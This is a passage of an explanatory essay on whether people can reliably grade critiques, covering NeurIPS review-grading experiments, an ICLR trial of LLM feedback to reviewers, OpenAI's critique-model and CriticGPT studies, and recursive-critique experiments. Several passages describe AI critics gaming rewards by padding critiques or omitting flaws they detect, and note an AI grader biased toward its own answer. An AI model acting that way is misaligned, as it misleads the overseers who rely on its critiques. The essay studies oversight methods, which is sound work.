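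A rise of 0.56 points is quite large for this scale. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the underlying quality of reviews has a variance of 0.581, or a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Padding an average review would therefore give it the score expected of a review better than about three quarters of the others. Padding raised the scores given by meta-reviewers somewhat less than those given by ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but only 124 meta-reviewers took part, so the difference could easily be chance.

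The experiment used only ten reviews and nearly tripled their length, which is more padding than most reviewers would add. The graders also hadn't handled the papers, and people who had might be harder to fool. Still, an AI critic trained on grades like these could raise its reward by repeating itself, which is much easier than finding another flaw.

Marking down long reviews would be a mistake, because a careful reviewer often has more to say. The guidelines in *ProReviewer* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews, tell annotators to ignore length, though it's not clear that people can. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split each review into separate points, and count those as well as the characters. Counting points should catch a critic who repeats the same one, but it would still reward a critic who lists many different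 suspicions.

### Authors grading reviews of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than anyone, so they should be good at spotting a reviewer's mistakes, but they also want their papers accepted. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, authors gave much higher grades to reviews that recommended acceptance, while the other three kinds of grader showed no strong preference.

Authors' lower scores for negative reviews could be fair if those reviews really were worse. To test this, Goldberg and colleagues looked for pairs in which one author had graded two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review could be at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. Each review also needed grades from at least two people other than the authors, and the averages of those grades had to be within one point of each other. In these 418 pairs,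 authors scored the review recommending rejection 1.41 points lower on average. With ties counted as half, they preferred the favourable review 82% of the time.

The matching is imperfect because other people's ratings of the two reviews could differ by up to a point, and an author might notice a misreading that everyone else missed. But authors also marked the unfavourable reviews down by 0.97 points on coverage, and anyone can see whether a review comments on a paper's presentation without inside knowledge. The gap was widest, at 1.28 points, on whether the review supports its judgements, which is the question about correctness.

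These grades affected neither the decision on the paper nor the reviewer, so authors had nothing to gain from them. The bias could well be worse if authors did have something to gain. An AI grading critiques of its own answer would be in a similar position to these authors.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) suggests that conferences first show authors only the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions. Authors would grade these before seeing the weaknesses and the score. This ought to remove much of the bias in authors' ratings, but authors would be grading the review without seeing its criticisms. They could tell whether the reviewer had read the paper carefully but not whether the flaws the reviewer reported were real, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

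### Whether people agree more about reviews than about papers

If critiques are easier to grade than answers, independent graders should agree more about reviews than about papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared the two using cases where two people had graded the same two reviews. They counted a disagreement when the graders ranked the reviews in opposite orders, and dropped ties. Random grades would produce disagreement half the time. The graders disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, depending on whether the comparison used the overall score or one of the four criteria. The same calculation for the criteria that reviewers used to score papers at NeurIPS 2016 had given 25% to 30%, so people agreed no more about reviews than about papers.

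A second comparison separates the reasons why grades differ. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a simple model in which each grade is the sum of three parts:

grade = quality of the review + generosity of the grader + noise

Generosity is how far a grader tends to score above or below others on everything. Noise is whatever is left, such as a grader's personal reaction to one review. The conference's organisers had fitted the same model to the scores that reviewers gave papers in 2014. If the variance in quality is set to 1, the estimates are:

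| | Reviews (2022) | Papers (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from generosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Variance from noise | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Share of one grade's variance due to quality | 1/(1 + 0.44 + 1.47) = 34% | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.01) = 45% |
| Share when three graders are averaged | 61% | 71% |

(The 0.44 is for graders other than authors. Authors varied more in their generosity, at 0.78, which lowers the share for one grade to 31%.)

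The last row comes from dividing the generosity and noise by three, which gives 1/(1 + 1.91/3) for reviews and 1/(1 + 1.20/3) for papers. A supervisor could also ask each grader to compare two reviews instead of scoring them separately. The grader's generosity would then cancel out, and the share due to quality would rise to 1/(1 + 1.47), or about 40%. For papers it would rise to about 50%, so the gap between reviews and papers would remain.

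The share seems to be lower for reviews because their scores are noisier and vary more with the scorer's generosity, not because reviews are more alike in quality than papers. Reviewers scored papers out of 10. If those scores are shrunk to fit a 7-point scale, the standard deviation of quality is about 0.75 points for papers and 0.76 for reviews. The standard deviation of noise is about 0.76 points for papers and 0.92 for reviews, and that of generosity is 0.33 for papers and 0.51 for reviews.

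Graders also disagreed about what makes a review good overall. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the single rule that best predicts people's overall scores from their scores on the four criteria, requiring that a higher score on a criterion never lower the overall score. The best rule was wrong by 0.45 points on average. For scores given to papers at the same conference, the error was 0.40 points after adjusting for the longer scale. Part of the error for reviews could come from real differences between them that the four criteria don't capture.

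These comparisons are between different groups of people, in different years and on different scales. The most important difference may be effort. NeurIPS reviewers have a formal duty to assess a paper and take part in a discussion about it, while the people grading reviews were volunteers whose grades had no consequences. The volunteers might have been more careful if a reviewer's reputation had depended on their grades, although Goldberg and colleagues point out that high stakes would also give people a reason to grade dishonestly.

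Even if the figures are right, grading reviews could be a better use of people's time than reviewing papers. On these estimates, averaging five people's grades of a review is about as reliable as averaging three people's scores of a paper. Grading a review would therefore give more reliability per hour if it takes less than about 60% of the time needed to review the paper. That seems very likely if graders mostly read the review, and less likely if they check every claim in it.

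Shared standards seem to improve agreement a good deal. The medical editors in Love and colleagues' study had discussed their scale together, and a single editor's score had a reliability of about 0.66, nearly twice the 34% at NeurIPS. In *TADDLE* (2026), which tests a tool for detecting poor AI-written reviews, two annotators scored 90 reviews from 1 to 5 and reached a weighted kappa of 0.73, though the set may have included plainly bad reviews, which would make agreement easier. But Kuznetsov and colleagues got low agreement when they tried to reuse another team's grading guidelines, and had to write their own.

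### Two committees for the same paper

The 45% figure for papers is probably too high. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, which shows more directly how reliable people's judgements of papers are.

The first experiment, in 2014, covered 166 papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The organisers duplicated 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and meta-reviewer, who did not know the other copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

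Leike cited this 77% agreement as evidence that checking research is much easier than doing it. Corrected for chance, the agreement is a kappa of only 0.34. The 77% figure also includes, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The selection of top papers, which the conference honours with a talk or a special mention, was close to random. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. On 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

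Some of these papers could reasonably have been either accepted or rejected. Meta-reviewers marked the decisions they considered borderline. The disagreement falls to 16% if a borderline acceptance counts as consistent with a rejection, and a borderline rejection counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance. Two committees can also disagree when neither has missed a flaw, because one may value a new idea more than the other does.

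The 2021 experiment gives another estimate of the reliability of a single reviewer's score for a paper. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found that NeurIPS papers in 2021 usually had four reviews. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of four scores would correlate at 0.586 if each score had a reliability of about 26%, which is well below the 45% from the 2014 model and also below the 34% for grades of reviews.

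The 2014 data show the same conflict. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores, while the model implies about 0.71 for averages of three reviewers. Huang's analysis of nine years of reviews at another conference suggests one reason. Reviewers see each other's scores and move closer together during discussion, and a model fitted to the final scores counts this as agreement about quality. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores barely rose with discussion, from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 at the end.

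The 34% for reviews may be inflated too, because the model counts a shared preference for long reviews as part of quality. So the evidence doesn't establish whether people agree more about papers or about reviews. Both kinds of grade are unreliable unless several people give them.

Neither experiment shows which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the review scores of papers accepted in 2014 and their citation counts seven years later. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the conference had already rejected the lowest-scoring papers and citations also depend on fashion. Still, it gives no reason to treat a reviewer's score as a good measure of a paper's worth.

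### Comments on particular faults

Graders may find it easier to agree on a particular fault in a review than on how good the review is. In *ReviewScore* (2025), annotators split reviews into separate points and graded each one by their own criteria. At least two annotators usually agreed when a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or asked a question it already answered. They found it harder to decide how much weight to give each part of a point. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists grade single criticisms instead of whole reviews.

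*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run in late 2024, of how reviewers respond when told about such faults. The trial covered reviews of papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is similar to NeurIPS. The researchers built a system that read the paper and the review and commented on particular passages in the review, but did not grade it. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks.

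The system used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a leading language model at the time. Two each wrote a list of comments, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Four automatic tests then checked, among other things, that the comments made a constructive suggestion and did more than repeat the reviewer's words. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

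Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned each paper to one of three groups, in which the system would comment on all, half or none of its reviews. This selected 22,467 reviews for comments and left 22,364 as a control group. The system posted comments on 18,946 of the selected reviews, and most of the rest were good enough not to need any. Reviewers got the comments about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them. The papers' authors and meta-reviewers never saw the comments.

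Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so about a third of those revisions would probably have happened anyway. The 26.6% is slightly inflated because it excludes reviews that were selected for comments but got none. If none of those reviewers had revised, including them would still give a rate of 22%. An AI judge estimated that reviewers acted on 12,222 of the 69,836 comments (17.5%).

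Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In ICLR's summary of the trial, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar write that the comments improved quality "in 89% of the cases". But the researchers only compared reviews by people who had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore doesn't cover most reviewers, who took none of the advice.

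Reviewers who revised after getting comments also made their reviews 80 words longer on average, and the NeurIPS experiment shows that people prefer longer reviews even when the extra words are useless. Length alone probably doesn't explain an 89% preference, since adding almost 500 words of padding at NeurIPS produced a preference of only 64%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the graders at NeurIPS never saw both versions.

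In the examples that Thakkar and colleagues print, the AI's feedback improved some criticisms more than others. One reviewer had objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the AI asked why this was a problem, the reviewer named two earlier papers and pointed to an appendix in one that showed how the method behaves without the assumption. A grader could look up the appendix, so this revision made the criticism easier to check. Another reviewer had complained that the paper tested its method on only one kind of image task. The AI suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The questions made the review more useful to the authors but added no support for the criticism.

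A third reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI replied that the paper already gave results for one version of Llama. Instead of dropping the mistaken criticism, the reviewer replaced it with a request about a newer version and a particular dataset.

The system seldom commented on misunderstandings because Thakkar and colleagues required it to be certain of a mistake and to quote the passage of the paper that proved it. They also designed it not to suggest new criticisms, so it could not directly fix omissions. Most of its comments were requests for reviewers to be more specific about points they had already made.

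The comments made little difference to the later discussion or to acceptance rates. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for comments, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acceptance rates can't show whether the decisions got better, because a conference could correct as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections without changing the rate.

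The ICLR reviewers responded much more clearly than the medical referees whose grades did not rise after editors sent them written feedback. But the medical trial measured the quality of reports on later papers, while the ICLR reviewers could revise a review they had just written, with the fault pointed out and the paper still fresh in their minds. Thakkar and colleagues did not check whether the same reviewers wrote better reviews the next time. They also had no group that received only an overall grade, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from specific comments and how much from a prompt reminder to look at the review again.

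## OpenAI's AI critics, rated by people

Two OpenAI studies began the practice of training language models to write critiques and having people grade the critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Newer models have long since overtaken those in both studies. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The studies are still useful because the researchers knew some of the flaws in the answers and could check people's grades against them.

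### Misleading summaries

In the 2022 study, each answer was a short summary of one aspect of a text. One was supposed to give the setting of a story about a quiet king. It described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

Saunders and colleagues trained each model to imitate people on several tasks at once: writing summaries, predicting whether a summary had any flaws, writing a critique naming one, and predicting whether a person would call a critique valid and helpful. The last task amounts to grading critiques, and its training data contained about 42,000 human judgements.

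The researchers then asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques by the best model. Those who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. On summaries the model had written, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated the summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

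People who see a model's critiques might report more flaws only because they accept bad critiques. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write summaries with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and record what it was. Other contractors found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The contractors who wrote the summaries also judged every critique the others submitted. They considered 73% valid from people working alone and 71% from people with help, while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The help therefore improved recall with almost no loss of precision. People with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that takes about ten minutes.

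People can find more flaws in an answer without judging it more accurately. In an earlier experiment, the researchers tested whether critiques helped people choose the best of several summaries, taking the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made the choices more accurate, but the model's critiques helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

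Contractors also agreed no more about critiques than about summaries. When two people compared the same items, they agreed about 75% of the time in both cases, compared with 50% for random choices. Goldberg and colleagues found something similar for reviews and papers at NeurIPS.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their models could put into words every flaw they could detect. They compared three abilities by having a model write two summaries in answer to the same question and looking at the quality of the one they kept:

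- **Producing answers:** keep one of the two at random.
- **Telling good from bad:** keep the one that the model rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Stating the flaw:** have the model write a critique of each, ask a person how valid and serious each critique is, and keep the summary with the milder criticism.

The model's own ratings picked better summaries than its critiques did, so the model was detecting flaws it didn't state. The gap was about the same for small and large models, and it also appeared on a logic puzzle. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the ratings. Saunders and colleagues think the human check explains this, because a model can name a digit it only suspects is wrong and the person will confirm or reject it.

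A grader who reads only the critique misses a gap of this kind. Suppose a summary reverses an article's conclusion, and the model rates the summary as probably flawed, but its critique says only that the summary should give the author's name. The grader confirms that the name is missing and correctly records a valid but minor criticism, so a badly wrong summary passes. If developers train the model on such verdicts, they reward it for leaving out errors that it can detect.

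The gap can exist even when the model isn't hiding anything. A model might recognise the style of a contractor who often makes mistakes without being able to identify the specific mistake. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but struggle to explain how.

A critic can also point out flaws that a detector misses. McAleese and colleagues trained detectors to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues describe a case where critiques should have an advantage. If nobody knows about a type of security hole, people's labels can't teach a model to recognise code that contains it. A critic might still point out the hole, because it can predict that a person could confirm it.

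Saunders and colleagues also compared grading critiques with grading answers, using pairs of honest and misleading summaries. One method picked the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. The other generated several critiques of each summary, scored them for predicted helpfulness, and picked the summary whose top score was lower. Generating more critiques made the second method more accurate, but its accuracy never reached that of direct rating and seemed to be levelling off below it.

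One likely reason is that a critique can be helpful without pointing out a serious flaw. In one of the paper's samples, the critique was that "principals" should be "principles". The model gave it a helpfulness score of 0.73, and the contractor also marked it helpful. On this measure, a spelling mistake in an honest summary could count as much as a false claim in a misleading one. Saunders and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict severity would do better. They also note that people could judge these summaries quite well without critiques, which left little room for improvement.

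### Training CriticGPT on people's comparisons

McAleese and colleagues made the grader's job easier by making sure that the grader knew about at least one flaw in the answer. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor takes Python code written by ChatGPT and plants a subtle bug in it. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates several references to the same list, so changing one changes them all.
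2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checks that an AI critic misses it in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers didn't strictly enforce this.)
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. AI critics wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict how contractors rank the critiques overall.
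5. They then train the critic on the reward model's scores by reinforcement learning.

The contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure agreement, McAleese and colleagues had several people rate the same critiques of code with planted bugs.

| Question about the critique | What it measures | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the planted bug? | Recall, for one known flaw | Clearly the highest |
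| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Omissions | Lower |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | False alarms | Lower |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | Trivial criticisms | Lower |
| How concise is it? | Length | Not reported |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Overall helpfulness | Low without a known bug, better with one |

Raters agreed more on a specific question with a known answer. To answer it, they only have to compare the critique with a description of the bug, without finding the bug themselves or even fully understanding the code. For most of the other questions, they have to go back to the code.

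When two raters compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings, they often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. The description probably isn't the only reason, since planted bugs were more severe than natural ones, and a critique that misses a severe bug is easier to mark down.

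Agreement among raters seems to have mattered for training as well. Critics trained only on comparisons for unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people graded this test. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements produced a worse reward model. The critics may also have learned less from the unaltered code because much of it had no serious bug to find.

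The contractors who planted the bugs were biased judges, however, and usually rated their own descriptions of the bugs more highly than independent raters did. Even so, they sometimes admitted that an AI's critique was more helpful or more complete than theirs.

### People, CriticGPT and the two together

The researchers tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural bugs, which were ChatGPT errors that a contractor had already caught. They compared its critiques with those of contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The raters didn't know who had written which critique, but they had a description of the known bug.

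On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. ChatGPT without the special training also beat the contractors. When McAleese and colleagues looked for reasons, they found that the contractors made fewer comments and often didn't know the software libraries involved, and that some of the bugs were very hard to find.

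The results on natural bugs were closer:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person using CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

These are preferences, so they don't measure how many more bugs CriticGPT found. On the separate questions, people working alone invented the fewest problems but wrote the least complete critiques. CriticGPT's critiques were more complete but contained many more invented problems, though fewer than ChatGPT's. People who edited a critique from CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, and their rate of invented problems was between the rates for people alone and CriticGPT alone.

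In these teams, people in effect graded CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and seldom adding their own. This explains why they improved the critiques' precision much more than their recall. It also fits the idea that checking a named flaw is easier than finding a new one.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT named a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that critiques reveal flaws that people miss. The comparison favors CriticGPT, though, because the 24% covers only answers in which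 it had already reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a false alarm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

In a harder test, the researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems, where only one solution in each pair passed all the official tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. An AI critique of each solution made no significant difference to their accuracy, even though they did badly on the hardest problems. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because they sampled ChatGPT many times to get these solutions but sampled only one critique of each. The critiques also came from an early version of the critic, so a better one might have helped.

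### Bugs found against bugs invented

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It forces the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and samples four ways of doing so. It keeps the two critiques that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each, and repeats this until it has 28 critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

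reward model's score + bonus × number of passages quoted

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0, and one with five scores 0.4. A bonus of 0.1 per comment brings the totals to 1.2 and 0.9, so the procedure picks the short critique. A bonus of 0.3 brings them to 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. The researchers tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average, and used four comments for most of their results.

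Without the search, CriticGPT had become cautious. Its comments were right more often than ChatGPT's, but it could be less thorough on natural bugs, and it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The reward model, which predicted people's preferences, had led to this balance between accuracy and thoroughness, and the researchers had to add the bonus themselves to get a different one.

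The balance that raters prefer need not be the best one. The raters compared four critiques without testing which would lead to better judgements of the code or a better model after training. To find that out, the researchers would have had to collect separate training data for each setting and train a model on each, which was too expensive. They say they don't know which balance is best. The raters also knew about one real bug beforehand, so an invented bug was less likely to mislead them than to mislead someone relying on the critique.

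The right balance depends on what the critique is for. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment roughly as follows:

value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5, a comment needs at least a 23% chance of being right to be worth making. If checking takes no time, the threshold falls to about 8%. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when they use automated checks to train a model that writes code, because missing an error is worse there. They gave up some recall for precision in the reviewer that programmers use, since people ignore a tool that often wastes their time.

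That later reviewer can also read the whole codebase and run the code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate is a useful grade because it comes from people who know what the code is supposed to do, but it doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

### The bugs nobody had caught

McAleese and colleagues admit that planted bugs are quite different from the errors that language models make. Their natural bugs only partly solve this problem, because a contractor had already caught every one of them, and they were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find. Neither set contains natural errors that people overlook, which are the ones supervisors most need help with. The researchers looked for such errors only in the test on "flawless" answers, where they had no list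 of errors to check against.

The tasks were also short. Code with a planted bug averaged about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each bug was in one place. The study didn't cover bugs caused by several distant parts of a program interacting, which are harder to describe in a critique and harder for a grader to confirm. Many of the raters could also have judged the code themselves, given enough time, so the results provide little evidence about graders who could never judge the answer.

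Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of harder answers with known flaws, to address some of these problems. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts confirmed that each answer was correct or marked what was wrong with it. Some flaws are artificial, but those in one set of medical answers are all mistakes a language model made by itself. For 80% of the wrong answers in that set, the best model tested named the flaw the experts had identified. A single clinician did so for 34%.

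The collection also shows that models can still detect a flaw without being able to say what it is. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. Luck may explain some of this gap, since it is much easier to guess that a solution is flawed than to guess where. All the models in this study are from 2025 or earlier.

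The programming set allows a fairly direct comparison between judging an answer and judging a critique. For each program, Recchia and colleagues have arguments that it is correct or incorrect. A grader can judge the program or an argument about it, and can then explain what is wrong with a flawed argument. The first two rows give F1 for recognising correct items, and the last two give the share of flawed arguments where the grader named the same problem as the experts.

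| Task | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a program is correct | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Judge whether an argument about a program is sound | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Name the problem in a flawed argument | 60% | 77% |
| Name it when the argument's verdict was right | 26% | 40% |

Judging the argument was no easier than judging the program, and for people it was harder. The set of arguments contains a larger share of flawed items, which lowers F1 somewhat, but that would explain only about a tenth of the drop. A more likely reason is that nearly half of the flawed arguments have the right verdict but the wrong reasons. For example, the verdict that a program fails might be correct, but the line identified as the cause might work. Recchia and colleagues found that both people and models often missed errors in such arguments.

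The 26% partly reflects disagreement between experts about how to describe the error, and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. But a grader who checks only whether a critique reaches the right verdict would give all of these arguments full marks, even though a programmer who trusted one of them would try to fix the wrong line.

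## People judging critiques of critiques on exam questions

Recchia and colleagues' participants found it harder to judge an argument about a program than the program itself. Wen and colleagues expected the opposite, and tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They compare the idea to large organisations, where managers judge their subordinates' assessments instead of going through the details themselves. The AI developer DeepSeek used a similar idea when it trained a model to check the flaws another model had identified in mathematical proofs.

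They also tested their conjecture that each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one before. If so, a person who could not judge an AI's answer could move up the levels until they reached one they could judge.

### How the levels work

Wen and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions. At every level, the participant ends by answering the exam question, but has more to read first:

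1. **Answer:** the participant reads the question, picks an option and explains the choice.
2. **Critique:** the participant reads the question and two other people's answers, discusses their strengths and errors, and picks an option.
3. **Critique of critiques:** the participant reads the question, the two answers and two critiques of them, discusses the critiques, and picks an option.
4. **Third-level critique:** the participant reads all of that and two critiques of critiques, and picks an option.

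Participants can reject everything they have read and choose an option that nobody else chose. Wen and colleagues see this as the main difference from debate, where the judge has to declare one side the winner.

One example in the guidelines is a reading-comprehension question about which option does not reflect the value of passing on traditional crafts. One answer is option A, about farm tools. The other is option B, about medical pottery, on the grounds that the passage mentions pottery only for the kitchen. Both critics side with B. In the guidelines' example of a good critique of these critiques, the participant agrees on B and objects that one critic has not properly explained why A is wrong, but adds that this makes no difference because B is clearly right. In the bad example, the participant writes only that both critics are correct and the answer is B. The two examples would get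 the same accuracy score, which depends only on the option chosen.

### Accuracy at equal effort

The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full time labelling data for AI. They took five tests of 64 questions each: English reading, mathematics, Chinese reading, puzzles about sequences of figures, and reasoning questions from China's civil service exam. Wen and colleagues assigned people to levels at random, so the same people worked at every level. Participants could not look anything up and had a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question.

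Accuracy rose at every level. In mathematics, participants were right 66.3% of the time when answering, 82.5% when writing critiques and 90.6% when writing critiques of critiques. But each critique of critiques also used the work of four other people. Wen and colleagues therefore count the total effort, treating every contribution as equal to one answer:

- critique = 2 answers + 1 critique = 3 units
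- critique of critiques = 2 answers + 2 critiques + 1 critique of critiques = 5 units
- third-level critique = 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 units

Five units are also enough for five separate answers, or for two answers and three critiques of them. Wen and colleagues took a majority vote among the five answers and another among the three critiques, breaking ties at random. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

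| Test | One answer | One critique | Five answers, by vote | Three critiques, by vote | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of effort | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese | 71.6 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

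The important comparison is between the last two columns. In both, two people have answered the question and two others have written critiques. The fifth person either writes another critique, which is counted in a vote, or reads the existing critiques and judges them. Judging them gained 4 points in mathematics, 2.6 on the figure puzzles, 1 on the civil service questions and almost nothing on the other two tests.

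One question is worth 1.6 points, so the gain in mathematics is between two and three questions. Across all five tests, the gain is about five questions out of 320, which could easily be due to chance. A critique of critiques beat a single critique by an average of 4.6 points but beat three critiques by 1.6, so about two thirds of the apparent advantage came from using more people's work.

The table better supports the simpler claim that critiques help. A single critique was right 76% of the time on average, the same as a vote among five answers, but took three units of effort instead of five.

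Wen and colleagues tried third-level critiques only in English and mathematics, where these critiques did somewhat better by this comparison. In English, a third-level critique was right 67.2% of the time, while a vote among five critiques and a vote among three critiques of critiques were each right about 63% of the time. In mathematics it was right 93.8% of the time, against 88.3% and 91.1% for the two votes. The leads over the better vote are again only two or three questions on each test, but they are in the direction Wen and colleagues predicted.

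They also used a second baseline, a majority vote over all the options people chose at earlier levels, to test whether participants were doing more than following the majority. Participants beat it easily, but it is a weak baseline. At the critique level it has only two votes, one from each answer. If the votes agree, it returns the shared answer, and if they disagree, it picks one at random, so on average it is exactly as accurate as a single answer.

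At the next level, the count combines the two critiques with the two less accurate answers. The result was less accurate than a single critique on all five tests (81.3% against 82.5% in mathematics), so a participant could beat this baseline by copying one of the critiques at random.

### Time and confidence

Participants were also faster at the higher levels on most tests, even though they had more to read. In Chinese, they averaged 17.8 minutes for an answer, 13.9 for a critique and 10.3 for a critique of critiques. On four of the five tests, writing a critique of critiques took one to four minutes less than writing a critique. In mathematics, where critiques of critiques improved accuracy the most, they took almost a minute longer.

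The time saved is some evidence that the task is easier, and it is a real advantage when accuracy is about the same. On the Chinese test, replacing the third critique with a critique of critiques saved nearly four minutes without reducing accuracy. But people might also have saved time by skimming when the two critics agreed, which would be harmless if the critics were right but most harmful if both were wrong.

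Participants' confidence rose too. In English, they rated it at 3.1 out of 5 for answers, 3.3 for critiques, 3.5 for critiques of critiques and 3.8 at the third level. Wen and colleagues take this as a further sign that the task gets easier. However, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy across subjects. On two harder tests used later, participants working alone were more accurate in mathematics than in English (44% against 34%) but less confident (2.2 against 3.2). People might also become more confident because several others agree, whether or not those others are right.

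### What the participants were judging

The experiment measured how often people answered an exam question correctly after reading critiques, not how well they graded the critiques. Suppose both critics choose the right option, but one relies on a false statement about the passage. Participants will choose the right option and get the same score whether they believe the false statement or spot it. Recchia and colleagues found that people often miss errors in arguments that reach the right verdict, and this experiment would not detect such misses.

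Accuracy could also rise without the judging getting any easier. In mathematics, each of the two critiques a participant reads is right 82.5% of the time, so someone who understood nothing and copied one of them would score 82.5%. Copying an answer at the level below would score 66.3%. Measuring the difficulty of the judging would require checking how often people side with the right critique when the other is wrong.

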